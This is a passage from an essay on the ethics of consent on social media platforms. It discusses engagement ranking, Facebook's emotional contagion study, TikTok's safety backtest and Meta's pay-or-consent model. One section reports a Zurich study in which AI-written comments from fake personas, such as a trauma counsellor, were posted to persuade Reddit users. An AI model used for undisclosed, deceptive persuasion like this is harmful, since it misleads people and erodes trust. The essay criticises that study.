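| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All rows except the first show averages on a seven-point scale. People picked the scandal more often and enjoyed it more, but afterwards thought less of it and of the company that had recommended it. They were also willing to pay somewhat more per month for the service that based its recommendations on their ideals. A platform that used only the first row to choose its recommendations would recommend scandals.

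This is good evidence that the two kinds of preference can differ and that a system can target either, but weaker evidence about which one makes people better off, despite the paper's title. The researchers asked everyone to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, and collected ratings immediately afterwards. Someone who has just read about pensions may say that the article did her good because articles about pensions are supposed to. The ratings also cover a single article rather than an evening's reading. If a service recommended worthy articles for a month, its users might go elsewhere for scandal.

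Both kinds of personalised recommendation also beat the random article on every measure, including how well spent people felt their time was. By their own account, people were better off with recommendations that followed their actual inclinations than with no personalisation.

Since then researchers have tried replacing the ranking on real platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a field experiment with 9,386 adult social media users, recruited between July and October 2024, who agreed to let the researchers alter their feeds. Some kept the platform's default ranking and the rest got one of five alternatives, four designed to reduce political polarisation and one to increase knowledge of the news. The experiment found significant effects on polarisation, users' positive experiences and active time, and the paper's subtitle describes the outcome as less polarisation "without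 Sacrificing Engagement". This weakens the argument that any departure from engagement ranking would ruin a platform, but it does not show that people want feeds ranked by their own stated wishes, because the researchers, not the users, chose what the new rankings should promote.

### When people stay because others do

Some reasons for using an app have nothing to do with any particular video. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for a few weeks, and gave them a reason to answer honestly. On average the students wanted money to leave, which by the usual reasoning shows that they benefit from the app. But on average they would also have paid for other students at their university to deactivate along with them.

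The two answers are consistent. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes and plans that others share on the app, but if all the students leave, there is less to miss. So a student can prefer to stay while the others do and still wish that nobody used the app. Her daily use is rational and is good evidence that she prefers to stay, but it doesn't show whether she wishes that nobody used the app.

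None of the Commission's proposed remedies addresses this problem. Even if TikTok removed viewing time from its formula and obeyed every press of the button, the student would still use the app because her friends do. No setting lets her express a preference about whether other people use it. The problem also challenges the view that individual consent is enough to justify such a service, since every student can agree to the terms with full understanding and they can all still regret the result.

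### The case for keeping viewing time

The most practical objection to the Commission's remedy is that people rarely state their preferences. Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom receive survey answers or "do not recommend" clicks, so they still rank mainly by engagement. Ines watches perhaps a hundred videos in an evening and comments on none. A system that waited for her instructions would have very little information about her and might have to show her whatever is popular.

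Even when people give a feed instructions, they may not prefer the result. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared two ways of collecting those instructions. People interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline 29 per cent of the time. For people who set their preferences manually in a structured form, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The form therefore had no measurable benefit, and a law that merely obliged platforms to offer more settings might have none either. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) reached a compatible conclusion about a tool for the social network Bluesky. They tested it on only seven people and then ten, but those people's experience depended less on how many controls they had than on whether they could see what a control had done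 and correct it.

Khambatta and colleagues' method suggests a partial answer to the shortage of data on explicit preferences. They asked a few hundred people about their ideals and then predicted other people's ideals from behaviour. A platform could do the same by surveying a small sample of its users, so the shortage is much less severe than it looks. Most users, however, would get a feed fitted to a prediction of what they would say. That is a better target, but the platform would still be inferring it from their behaviour, without their having stated anything.

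A second objection is that stated preferences, such as Ines's interest in documentaries about soil, are aspirational. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people offered an article that matched their ideal preferences were less likely to pick it and enjoyed it less. A defender of engagement ranking can fairly ask why that lost enjoyment should count for nothing, since someone who has worked all day may deserve some light entertainment.

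People can fail to act on an aim without giving it up. An unwilling addict breaks his resolution every day but still wants to stop. That people often ignore these stated preferences is therefore a weaker objection than it sounds. Whether a person's statement deserves more weight than her conduct depends on further evidence, such as whether she keeps repeating it, whether she has put any effort into it, and whether she still stands by it after a pleasant evening of doing the opposite. Ticking "documentaries" when she set up the account took hardly any effort compared with pressing a hidden button 200 times.

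Following stated wishes can also make a feed worse for other people, because what people want on reflection is not always good for public life. Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly twenty that person had rated. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The twenty tweets may have included few civil ones from opponents, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

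Users also don't always want what is good for them, which creates a conflict between two of the Commission's aims: protecting vulnerable users from repeated videos about sadness and thinness, and giving more weight to users' explicit preferences. A girl who is starving herself may follow every SkinnyTok account she can find, search for the tag each morning and, if an interviewer asked, request more of it. A feed that followed her preferences would show her more of the videos the Commission wants to protect her from. Protecting her requires something like dispersion, whether she likes it or not, and that has to be justified by her health or her impaired capacity to decide, not by respect for what she says she wants.

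The remaining objection is paternalism. It fails where a user has pressed the button, because a company that then follows her refusal instead of her viewing time is deferring to her. If the company keeps showing her diet videos, it is claiming to know better than she does. The objection also has little force for children, since hardly anyone thinks a nine-year-old's viewing habits settle what she should see, and the KIDS Act would apply only to children. It is strongest against the proposal to remove viewing time from everyone's recommendations. Many adults like a feed that infers their tastes without their having to state them. They have not complained, and the evidence from Twitter and from Khambatta and colleagues suggests they are mostly getting things they are content to see.

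For them, changing the default would be enough. TikTok could leave viewing time out of the ranking unless the user turns it on, and explain in a sentence what turning it on will do. An adult who wants her viewing time to shape her feed could switch it on and so give permission for that use of her behaviour, which she does not give just by continuing to watch. Many people would never touch the setting, and their feeds might be duller. TikTok could find out how many people would switch it on and how many of those would leave it on after a month.

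## Experiments on users who were not asked

A company has to try a new default on some people to find out how they respond to it. Software companies do this constantly through A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compare what the groups do. They rarely ask these users first. Most of these tests trouble nobody, but three experiments on social media users caused outrage, and the experimenters failed the users in a different way in each.

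### Facebook's missing posts

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether their friends' moods would spread to them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two had been at Cornell University.

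Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Each time a user in one group loaded the feed, it dropped each positive post with a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, depending on the user's ID number. A second group's feeds dropped negative posts in the same way. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds dropped a similar share of posts at random. The hidden posts stayed visible on friends' pages and could appear in the feed later.

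People who saw fewer positive posts wrote one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest of these effects was about one missing positive word for every five people. Words are also an imperfect measure of mood, since someone may write more soberly without feeling sadder. The researchers replied that, at Facebook's scale, even their smallest effect would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. A tiny average effect could also mask a larger effect on a few people, and anyone who used Facebook in English could be in the experiment, including people with depression.

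The paper stated that all users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". But the policy in force at the time, dated September 2011, did not mention research or testing, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. Facebook added those words in May 2012, four months after the experiment. According to IAPP's *Facebook Added Research Exception to User Agreement Ex-Post*, the journalist Kashmir Hill observed that people who cited the policy to defend the study were relying on the later version. Facebook denied doing any research without permission, and said companies use customers' information to improve their services whether or not their policies include the word "research".

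The argument about that word matters less than it seems, because both versions of the policy cover what Facebook may do with information about its users, and the experiment also changed what they saw. Someone who lets a company analyse her records has not agreed to let it hide her friends' good news, so even the later wording would not have brought the experiment within her consent. Facebook's disclosure was also inadequate. The Common Rule, the United States policy on federally funded research, requires researchers to describe any foreseeable risks, as MIT Technology Review (2014) pointed out, and Facebook's policy described none.

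It is harder to say whether Facebook needed consent. Its software already left out most of what people's friends posted, and nobody had agreed to the selection it made. A research ethics board might well have judged the risk minimal and waived consent, but no board made that judgement. Cornell's board decided the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes, and Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (July 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, stood by the decision to publish but wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

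Given how small the effects were, the claim to have obtained consent is more objectionable than the missing posts. Researchers who request a waiver openly admit that nobody agreed, and someone outside the project has to decide whether that is acceptable. By treating the data policy as consent, these researchers avoided both the admission and the outside decision.

### AI commenters on r/changemyview

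On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite strangers to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over about four months, using accounts that posed as ordinary members. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

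The researchers compared three kinds of comment. For the generic kind, they gave a model only the post it was answering. For the personalised kind, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. For the third kind, the researchers trained a model on comments that had earned deltas. They falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

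In a draft paper, the researchers reported that personalised comments earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic comments 17 per cent, and comments from the specially trained model 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human commenters. The comparison with humans is loose, because nobody randomly assigned humans and models to the same posts, and a delta is a public gesture that may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The gap is still large. Personalised comments did barely better than generic ones, so profiling people from their old posts, the most intrusive part of the experiment, had little or no measurable benefit.

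The people who received these comments had agreed to something relevant by asking strangers to change their minds. But the forum's rules required commenters to disclose AI-generated text, so members could expect a comment presented as a trauma counsellor's to have been written by one. Readers reasonably treat a counsellor's description of what she has seen in her work as evidence, and here that evidence was invented. The Zurich researchers lied to users, whereas Facebook had told its users too little. Whether the comments were also manipulative depends on the account of manipulation, but either way the posters had not consented to them.

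Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one had gone through an ethics review. The university's committee called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. They also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

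When the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher. It also said that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing them would be disproportionate. The moderators objected that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

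The researchers argued that asking first would have spoiled the experiment, that they had checked each comment before posting it, and that society needs to know how persuasive such models are. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion with old posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. That method is less realistic, because it relies on people who read the arguments later and did not hold the opinion being challenged. But psychologists can also ask people in advance whether they would accept being misled about some detail of a study. The forum could have announced a month in which some commenters might be AI models and let members opt out. Members would have been more suspicious than usual, but people who argue with strangers online now have reason to be suspicious anyway.

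*Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* treats deception as a separate problem from missing consent, partly because it can erode public trust. On r/changemyview, that harm extends to people who never interacted with the accounts. For example, readers may doubt that the next man who describes being abused as a boy is a real person.

### TikTok's control group

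In August 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a TikTok document that a court had sealed. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, TikTok changed its ranking in 2021 to stop flooding users with harmful content, but kept 10 per cent of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version. The test ran for up to a year. Engineers call this a backtest, in which a company releases a change but withholds it from a random group of users to measure its effect.

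One member of that group was a 16-year-old boy from New York State. TikTok's system selected him at random on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. In March 2023, after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety, TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks. It found that 73 per cent dealt with themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking its rules, and almost 10 per cent broke them. The reviewers wrote that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, also quotes their explanation that TikTok had balanced safety against its ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

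The review does not establish that the new ranking would have saved him, or even how different his feed would have been, since that depends on how well the change worked. The reviewers recommended that future control groups contain less than 1 per cent of users and run for seven days. They noted that this would still leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok's executives on 19 August. They grant that "testing for effectiveness is common practice" (US Senate, 2026), but object that TikTok wanted to know whether safety would reduce engagement, and that it included minors in the test. Their 13 questions include whether TikTok assessed the risk beforehand, what the test showed about exposure to harmful content, and whether the company still runs such tests on minors.

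TikTok expressed sympathy for families who had suffered a loss, said it was deeply committed to users' safety, and called the 2022 test routine but said it had since refined its methods. New York's attorney general later added the experiment to a lawsuit against the company. In its court reply, TikTok confirmed that tests may leave some users with "the original experience" but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). The boy's parents had already sued for wrongful death. A judge dismissed their case in 2025 under Section 230, the law that shields American platforms from much liability for what users post, and their appeal was pending in August 2026.

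TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), published that December, told the public that the company was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or extreme dieting. It explained that such videos may be fine individually but "problematic if viewed in clusters". It did not mention a control group. An attentive reader might have worked out that a test needs one, but would have been unlikely to guess that she could be in it for a year.

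So TikTok withheld a fact that many users would have found relevant. Fuller terms of service would have helped only partly, because on Dougherty's view, people who skip the terms don't thereby take responsibility for being ignorant of a serious risk. The youngest users may also lack the capacity to consent, since they may understand what an experiment is but be unable to judge what weeks of sad videos could do to them.

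New York also alleges that TikTok experimented on users who had asked for protection. TikTok describes its Algo Refresh tool as a way to reset recommendations. According to the complaint, TikTok gave thousands of people who turned the tool on in 2023 a version that did nothing, and measured the effect on their time in the app and on advertising revenue (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). A product manager had objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

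If the allegation is true, this test is harder to defend than the backtest. Patients in a drug trial may also get a placebo, but they know that before they join. Algo Refresh users had refused their old recommendations, and TikTok kept showing them those recommendations while letting them believe it had stopped.

### When comparing two versions is innocent

Some defenders of the Facebook study pointed out that everyone on the internet runs A/B tests, as the Benton Institute's *Facebook Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study* records, but this is a weak defence because a common practice can still be wrong. The bioethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer has a better one. A company may usually introduce either of two designs for everyone without asking. If it gives each design to half its users instead, nobody receives anything the company was not entitled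 to give them, and it learns which design is better. Meyer calls people's objection to such a test the "A/B illusion", because they notice the experiment but overlook the usual alternative, which is to impose an untested design on everyone.

In 2019 Meyer and colleagues published 16 studies, with 5,873 participants in total, that support the diagnosis. In one scenario, a hospital director could remind doctors of the steps that prevent infections by printing them on the doctors' badges or on a poster. Participants tended to find either policy acceptable for all patients, but many objected to a director who randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which saved more lives. That objection is hard to justify, because patients in the experiment get the same care they might have had under a policy that participants tended to accept, and later patients get better care.

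The defence works well for much of what software companies do. Suppose the company behind Ines's cooking app is deciding whether to list ingredients above or below the photograph. It could choose either layout without consulting her, so it may also try both. Requiring consent for every such test would only encourage the company to guess.

Meyer defended the Facebook study on similar grounds. In 2012 nobody knew whether friends' happy posts cheered people up or made them feel left out, and Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw without knowing how this affected them. This is a fair reply to the objection that one group got an obviously worse feed. But the argument works only if Facebook could properly have given either version to everyone. It could hardly have justified permanently hiding up to nine-tenths of friends' cheerful posts from all its users, so the defence depends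 on the experiment having been short and mild. It also doesn't excuse the claim that users had given informed consent. The argument doesn't apply to the Zurich study, because researchers have no right to post any version of a fictitious counsellor's comments in someone else's forum.

TikTok's case is a harder test of the defence. Before 2021 the company could say the old ranking was the best it had. Once it had a version it believed was safer, keeping everyone on the old one would have needed a justification, so TikTok could no longer appeal to a right to give people either version. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* infers from the test's design that TikTok already expected an improvement. A company unsure about a feature normally tries it on a few people first, but TikTok gave the new ranking to nine users in ten.

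TikTok could answer that expecting an improvement is different from knowing that there will be one. Safety features often fail, and a control group is the best way to find out whether one works. If TikTok had released the change to everyone and assumed that it worked, vulnerable teenagers might have been worse protected in the long run. Medical researchers reason the same way when they withhold a promising drug from half the patients in a trial.

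The comparison with medicine supports some kind of test, but not the one TikTok ran. A drug trial measures what happens to the patients, who have agreed to take part, and an independent committee can stop it if one group does much worse. TikTok's own document indicates that it chose the size of the control group partly to measure the effect on daily active users, so the people in that group bore a risk to help answer a question about the company's business. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the group was too large and should have excluded minors.

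Making the control group so large had little scientific benefit. Suppose that half of all users open the app on a given day. With a control group of 1.5 million people, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference in daily users by about 0.04 percentage points, compared with about 0.014 for a group of 15 million. TikTok therefore left ten times as many people without the safeguard to get an estimate about three times as precise. A test lasting a few weeks, on a much smaller group of adults and with a rule for stopping early, would have shown whether the change reduced runs of sad videos, and Meyer's argument could defend such a test.

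Companies also say they cannot ask everyone. *Social Data* reports that researchers often regard consent from millions of people as impractical, but also notes efforts to collect it with less burden on participants. Asking is easier for a platform than for an outside researcher, because a platform can put a question on every user's screen. It could ask people once whether they are willing to join experiments that might affect their mood or health, and include only those who say yes. The results might not hold for other users, which is a real limitation, but medical researchers have accepted it for decades.

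### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

Facebook, the Zurich researchers and TikTok all had information they could have given people. Software that keeps learning after its release raises a different problem, because the company may not know what it is asking users to accept. When Ines joined the cooking app, nobody could have told her it would learn that she was drawn to collapsing cakes.

Some AI systems can change how they work over time, so nobody can know at the time of consent what the person is agreeing to in future. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) calls this the problem of radical ignorance. If valid consent had to be fully informed, nobody could validly consent to such a system. But consent to unforeseeable things often seems valid in other settings. The paper argues that this is because institutions can make up for imperfect information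 when they protect people's autonomy.

A patient who joins the first human trial of a drug cannot learn its side effects, because nobody knows them yet. She can still learn that an ethics board has approved the trial, that doctors will monitor her, and that she may leave whenever she likes. These protections limit the harm she could suffer from not knowing the side effects, and they let her change her mind as the facts emerge.

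Ignorance shared by both parties does not prevent valid consent on Bromwich and Millum's account, but it seems to rule out the grasp of major risks that Dougherty requires. On the institutional view, Dougherty's requirement might still be met. If a competent body is watching for serious harm and can stop the system, the person can know roughly how bad the harm may get without knowing what form it will take.

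Institutional safeguards can sometimes replace consent. In the United States, researchers may test emergency treatments on unconscious patients without their consent, but they must first consult the local community, announce the study publicly and set up an independent committee to monitor it. These requirements give other people a reason to trust a decision that the patients couldn't make, without treating the patients as having agreed.

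This approach has limits. An institution can compensate for what nobody knows, but it cannot excuse a company for hiding what it does know, and TikTok knew who was in its control group. The institution also needs some power. Zurich's committee gave sensible advice, but the researchers were free to ignore it, and TikTok's internal review came more than a year after the boy's death. People also need grounds for their trust, because a user who wrongly assumes that somebody is checking is reassured but not protected.

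A harder problem is that a learning system can change the person whose consent it relies on. Someone whose tastes have shifted a little each evening may not see a reason to leave, as a trial participant who feels ill can, so her right to leave protects her less. An outside body would have to look for changes that users have stopped noticing, and it would need a standard for deciding which changes are bad.

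For the cooking app, such protection could begin with limits on what the software may do, which its operators can set even when they can't predict what it will learn. The company might promise never to run tests on a child's account, never to optimize the ranking for longer sessions after ten at night, and to ask for consent again whenever it gives the software a new objective. An outside auditor with access to the logs could check that the company kept these promises and suspend the ranking if it didn't. Ines still wouldn't know what the app would learn about her, but she could decide whether to use it on those terms.

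## Meta's offer to pay or consent to tracking

People may be free to refuse terms but have to pay if they do. In November 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told its European users to choose between paying a monthly fee and letting it use their personal data for advertising. The screen stated the price openly, so the request for consent wasn't buried in terms of service. But many people presumably agreed to the tracking because they didn't want to pay, and European regulators have argued with Meta ever since about whether such consent is voluntary. The answer depends on how to tell a threat from an offer.

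### What European law requires of consent

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, and consent is one of six. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These requirements roughly correspond to voluntariness, scope, disclosure and a clear act of consenting. Under Article 7 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), people may withdraw consent at any time, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to show that they consented.

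Under the same article, anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a company provides a service only to people who agree to data processing that the service doesn't need. For example, a courier needs a customer's address but not her browsing history. If he refuses to deliver the parcel unless she provides both, her consent to share the browsing history is suspect. The article does not state that such consent is always invalid.

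National data protection authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board. Its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) gives four separate criteria for freely given consent. A person must be able to refuse without detriment, and there must be no clear imbalance of power between her and the company. The company must not make the service conditional on unnecessary processing, and it must let her consent to some purposes of processing and refuse others.

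This standard is stricter than most philosophical accounts of voluntariness. If a patient will die without an unpleasant drug, her consent to taking it is valid even though she would suffer a very great detriment by refusing. The difference makes some sense, because Meta sets the fee that users face if they refuse tracking, whereas the patient's detriment comes from her illness.

### The court's ruling and Meta's subscription

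The dispute began in 2019, when the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to stop combining people's Facebook data with data from other apps and websites without their consent. Facebook appealed, and a German court referred questions to the EU's highest court.

In July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it hard for Meta to track people without consent. It ruled that a company can claim to need data to perform a contract only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to the service (*CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, 2023). The court also held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether the consent was free, and that the company must prove it was.

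The dispute came to centre on a passage in which the court reasoned that users who refuse unnecessary processing must be offered, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", an equivalent alternative without it. Four months after the ruling, Meta introduced its subscription, announced at €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones, where Apple and Google take a share.

The EDPB responded in April 2024 that in most cases large platforms cannot obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between tracking and a fee. It accepted that the court had not prohibited such models in principle, but read the passage narrowly. The French and German versions of the judgment use phrases closer to "where appropriate" than to "if necessary", and the EDPB concluded that a company must justify charging at all, as well as the amount. It recommended offering another free version with ads that use little or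 no personal data, such as ads matched to the page or to topics the user picks from a list.

### The fine and the changes that followed

The European Commission enforced a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to a few very large companies it calls gatekeepers. Gatekeepers need users' consent to combine personal data across their services. The Act's preamble says they should offer people who refuse "a less personalised but equivalent alternative", and should not make access to the service conditional on consent.

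On 23 April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*), about half a day of Meta's 2024 revenue. The decision covered the pay-or-consent choice Meta offered from March to November 2024. The Commission told other regulators that its main reasons were the lack of an equivalent, less personalised alternative, the imbalance of power and the potential detriment to users.

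Meta had already changed the offer in November 2024, when it cut the subscription price and added a free version with ads that were less personalised. The Commission's decision did not cover this version. In June 2025 the Commission warned Meta of possible daily fines. In December Meta committed to presenting the choice differently, and it began doing so in January 2026.

| From | Free with personalised ads | Free with less personalised ads | Monthly price without ads |
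|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Yes | No | €9.99 on the web, €12.99 on phones |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes | €5.99 on the web, €7.99 on phones |
| January 2026 | Yes | Yes, on a screen shown to everyone who chooses ads | €5.99 on the web, €7.99 on phones |

The current prices, from Meta's March compliance report (Meta, 2026), are for one account. A second account adds €4 a month on the web or €5 on phones, so someone who uses both Facebook and Instagram on her phone pays €12.99 a month, or about €156 a year.

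A subscriber sees no ads, but Meta still personalises the rest of what she sees, for example by using what she has watched to choose the next video. Someone who chooses the free version with less personalised ads must first press "Agree" to the use of her data for ads, and can limit that use only on the next screen. Meta has a reason to ask for agreement, because those ads still use some personal data, but it asks before showing her the less personalised option.

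The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first effective choice of its kind on Meta's networks and says the Commission will gather evidence on its impact and uptake. LexisNexis reported that a spokesman called the undertaking "a very good step forward" but said it did not automatically close the case. Meta has appealed against the fine. Meta's report says that the new screen would become impossible to dismiss in March 2026 and schedules a final compulsory reminder for January 2027. At the end of 2026, European users can refuse most of the tracking without paying, but Meta still maintains that it was never obliged to offer them that option.

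### How to tell a threat from an offer

Robert Nozick proposed the best-known test for distinguishing threats from offers in his 1969 essay "Coercion". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she would have been in the normal and expected course of events. It is an offer if accepting it would leave her better off than in that course and refusing it would leave her no worse off. A robber who demands money at gunpoint makes a threat, because without him his victim would have kept both her money and her life.

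Nozick noticed that "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. In one of his examples, a dealer who usually sells an addict drugs for $20 says that today he will supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. Compared with the usual sale, which the addict predicted, this is a threat. But nobody has a moral duty to sell him drugs, and compared with getting none, it is an offer. Nozick tentatively suggested using whichever of the two courses the recipient prefers. The addict prefers the usual sale, so by this test the dealer is threatening him.

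The predicted course gives a strange result for Meta. Suppose Ines has used Facebook for years, mostly for a group where parents at her child's school arrange lifts and birthday parties. Before November 2023 she had a free account and Meta tracked her. If she now refuses both to pay and to consent, she loses an account she would otherwise have kept, which makes Meta's proposal a threat. Yet if she consents, nothing changes except that Meta now has her permission. It is also unclear what she should have predicted, since the court had just removed most of the legal basis for tracking her without consent.

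Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) argues that a proposal coerces someone when it threatens to leave her below her moral baseline, the position she has a right to be in, and she has no acceptable alternative to giving in. He compares two doctors who each ask a patient for $100 before treating him. The first is in private practice, and $100 is a fair price. The second works for a public health service that entitles the patient to free treatment, so only the second doctor's request is a threat.

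Meta's original proposal can be either kind, depending on what it owes Ines:

| What Meta owes her | Her position if she refuses tracking | The proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A free service without tracking | Worse than she is owed, since she must pay or leave | Threat |
| A service without tracking at a fair price | As good as she is owed, if the fee is fair | Offer at a fair fee, threat at a higher one |
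| No service | As good as she is owed, since Meta neither serves nor tracks her | Offer |

The court's remark about an appropriate fee fits the middle row, and the Commission's reading of the DMA fits the top one. This explains why the two sides could agree on every fact about the screen and still disagree about whether people consented freely. Once the DMA's duties applied to Meta in March 2024, the Commission could regard Meta as being like the public doctor. But a law can be mistaken about what people are owed, so the DMA doesn't settle what Meta morally owes its users.

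Wertheimer's other condition creates a difficulty for Meta's critics. Even if Meta owes Ines a free untracked service, €7.99 a month may be an acceptable alternative for her, in which case Meta has overcharged her but not coerced her. It isn't acceptable for a parent who has nothing left at the end of the month. The same tap could then be valid consent from Ines and invalid consent from the parent, and Meta cannot tell the two cases apart. The EDPB's worry that privacy could become a "premium feature reserved for the wealthy" is partly about this.

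Dougherty's account avoids the difficulty because it bars people from relying on consent that results from their own breach of duty, whether or not the other person had another option. So a well-off user's consent also fails if Meta owed her the free alternative. This seems the better result, since someone who pays a corrupt official a small bribe does not waive her right to free service just because she could afford the bribe.

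### Whether Meta owes anyone a service

Meta's case is stronger than the fine suggests. Lamb (2025), the company's vice president for legal affairs, presents it in *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*. Many European companies offer a choice between tracking and a subscription, and Lamb says that courts and data protection authorities in France, Denmark and Germany have supported the model. People pay for newspapers, telephones and broadband, and few people think these should be free because they are important. Meta's service also costs money to run, so people who want it have to contribute something.

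Lamb also argues that the free alternative works badly. Less personalised ads use almost 90 per cent less data, and Meta says that they produce 70 per cent fewer purchases and similar actions on its own sites and 61 per cent fewer elsewhere. Users also close almost 800 per cent more of these ads because they are, for example, irrelevant or repetitive. The drop in purchases and similar actions is a real loss to advertisers, especially small ones. The increase in closed ads is harder to interpret, because Lamb doesn't say how often people closed ads before. Meta had also said that this version would include some ads that people could not skip for a few seconds, which may have irritated them too.

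Lamb overstates the judgment when he says the court declared that a dominant company can obtain valid consent by offering a choice between a subscription and a free, personalised service. Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, also reads the judgment as allowing dominant companies to offer a paid version to users who reject data processing. But the formal ruling does not mention fees, and the court could not have approved a subscription that did not yet exist. *Discussing the European Commission's Meta ("pay or consent") decision with Eric Seufert* makes a better criticism. The Commission treated the DMA's requirement of a specific choice as separate from the GDPR's requirement of valid consent, although data protection authorities have long treated real choice as part of consent. This separation let the Commission avoid the court's words about a fee. However, the DMA's preamble describes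 an alternative that people can use without consenting, and legislators may ask more of a few dominant companies than of everyone else.

The comparison with newspapers is the best part of Meta's case, but it is weakest for products that people use mainly because other people are there. If Ines dislikes a newspaper's terms, she can read about the same election in another. If she leaves Facebook for a network that neither charges nor tracks, she won't find the school's parents there. The EDPB gives a very similar example of parents who need a platform to plan their children's activities. Economists call this a network effect, and it also keeps some students on TikTok while their friends are there.

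Established users also have more to lose, since they may have years of photographs, messages and contacts on the platform. They can download much of this, but a downloaded list of friends is of little use if the friends are still on Facebook. The EDPB is particularly concerned about services that attract many users while they are free and introduce the choice once people depend on them.

Market power therefore affects both of Wertheimer's conditions. It removes acceptable alternatives and bears on what users are owed. Other parents wrote the posts and answers that make up much of what Ines would lose by leaving. Meta deserves to be paid for the servers and software it supplies, but this doesn't entitle it to charge whatever people would give up to stay in touch with one another.

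This argument supports only the claim that a company in Meta's position should not make tracking the only way to avoid a fee when it could earn money from ads that use much less data. It does not support a right to a free service with no ads, and the EDPB itself says that platforms have no duty always to provide their services free of charge. If ads that use less data could not cover the cost of the service, the middle row of the table would apply, and a modest fee would be an offer. Meta complains that the free version is "potentially unviable". Comparing revenue per user with the cost of serving that user would test this, whereas a fall in purchases shows only that the free version is less profitable.

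On this view, the offer of November 2023 was closer to a threat than an offer, at least for people who depended on the network. The current version is much easier to defend. A user who now chooses personalised ads over less personalised ones pays nothing for either, so Meta can more plausibly say that she has chosen the tracking. *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), by the digital rights group EDRi, puts the objection more strongly, describing the original model as forcing people to pay for their right to privacy or accept commercial surveillance. That description is fair if privacy means not being tracked on a service people can't easily leave, but it is less fair to the many newspapers that use the same model, because their readers can leave.

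### What the choice of the free version reveals

Most users have chosen the free version over the subscription. A defender of revealed preference would conclude that they mind tracking less than they say. This argument has some force, because the subscription removes both ads and the tracking used for them, and many of the people who decline it could easily afford it.

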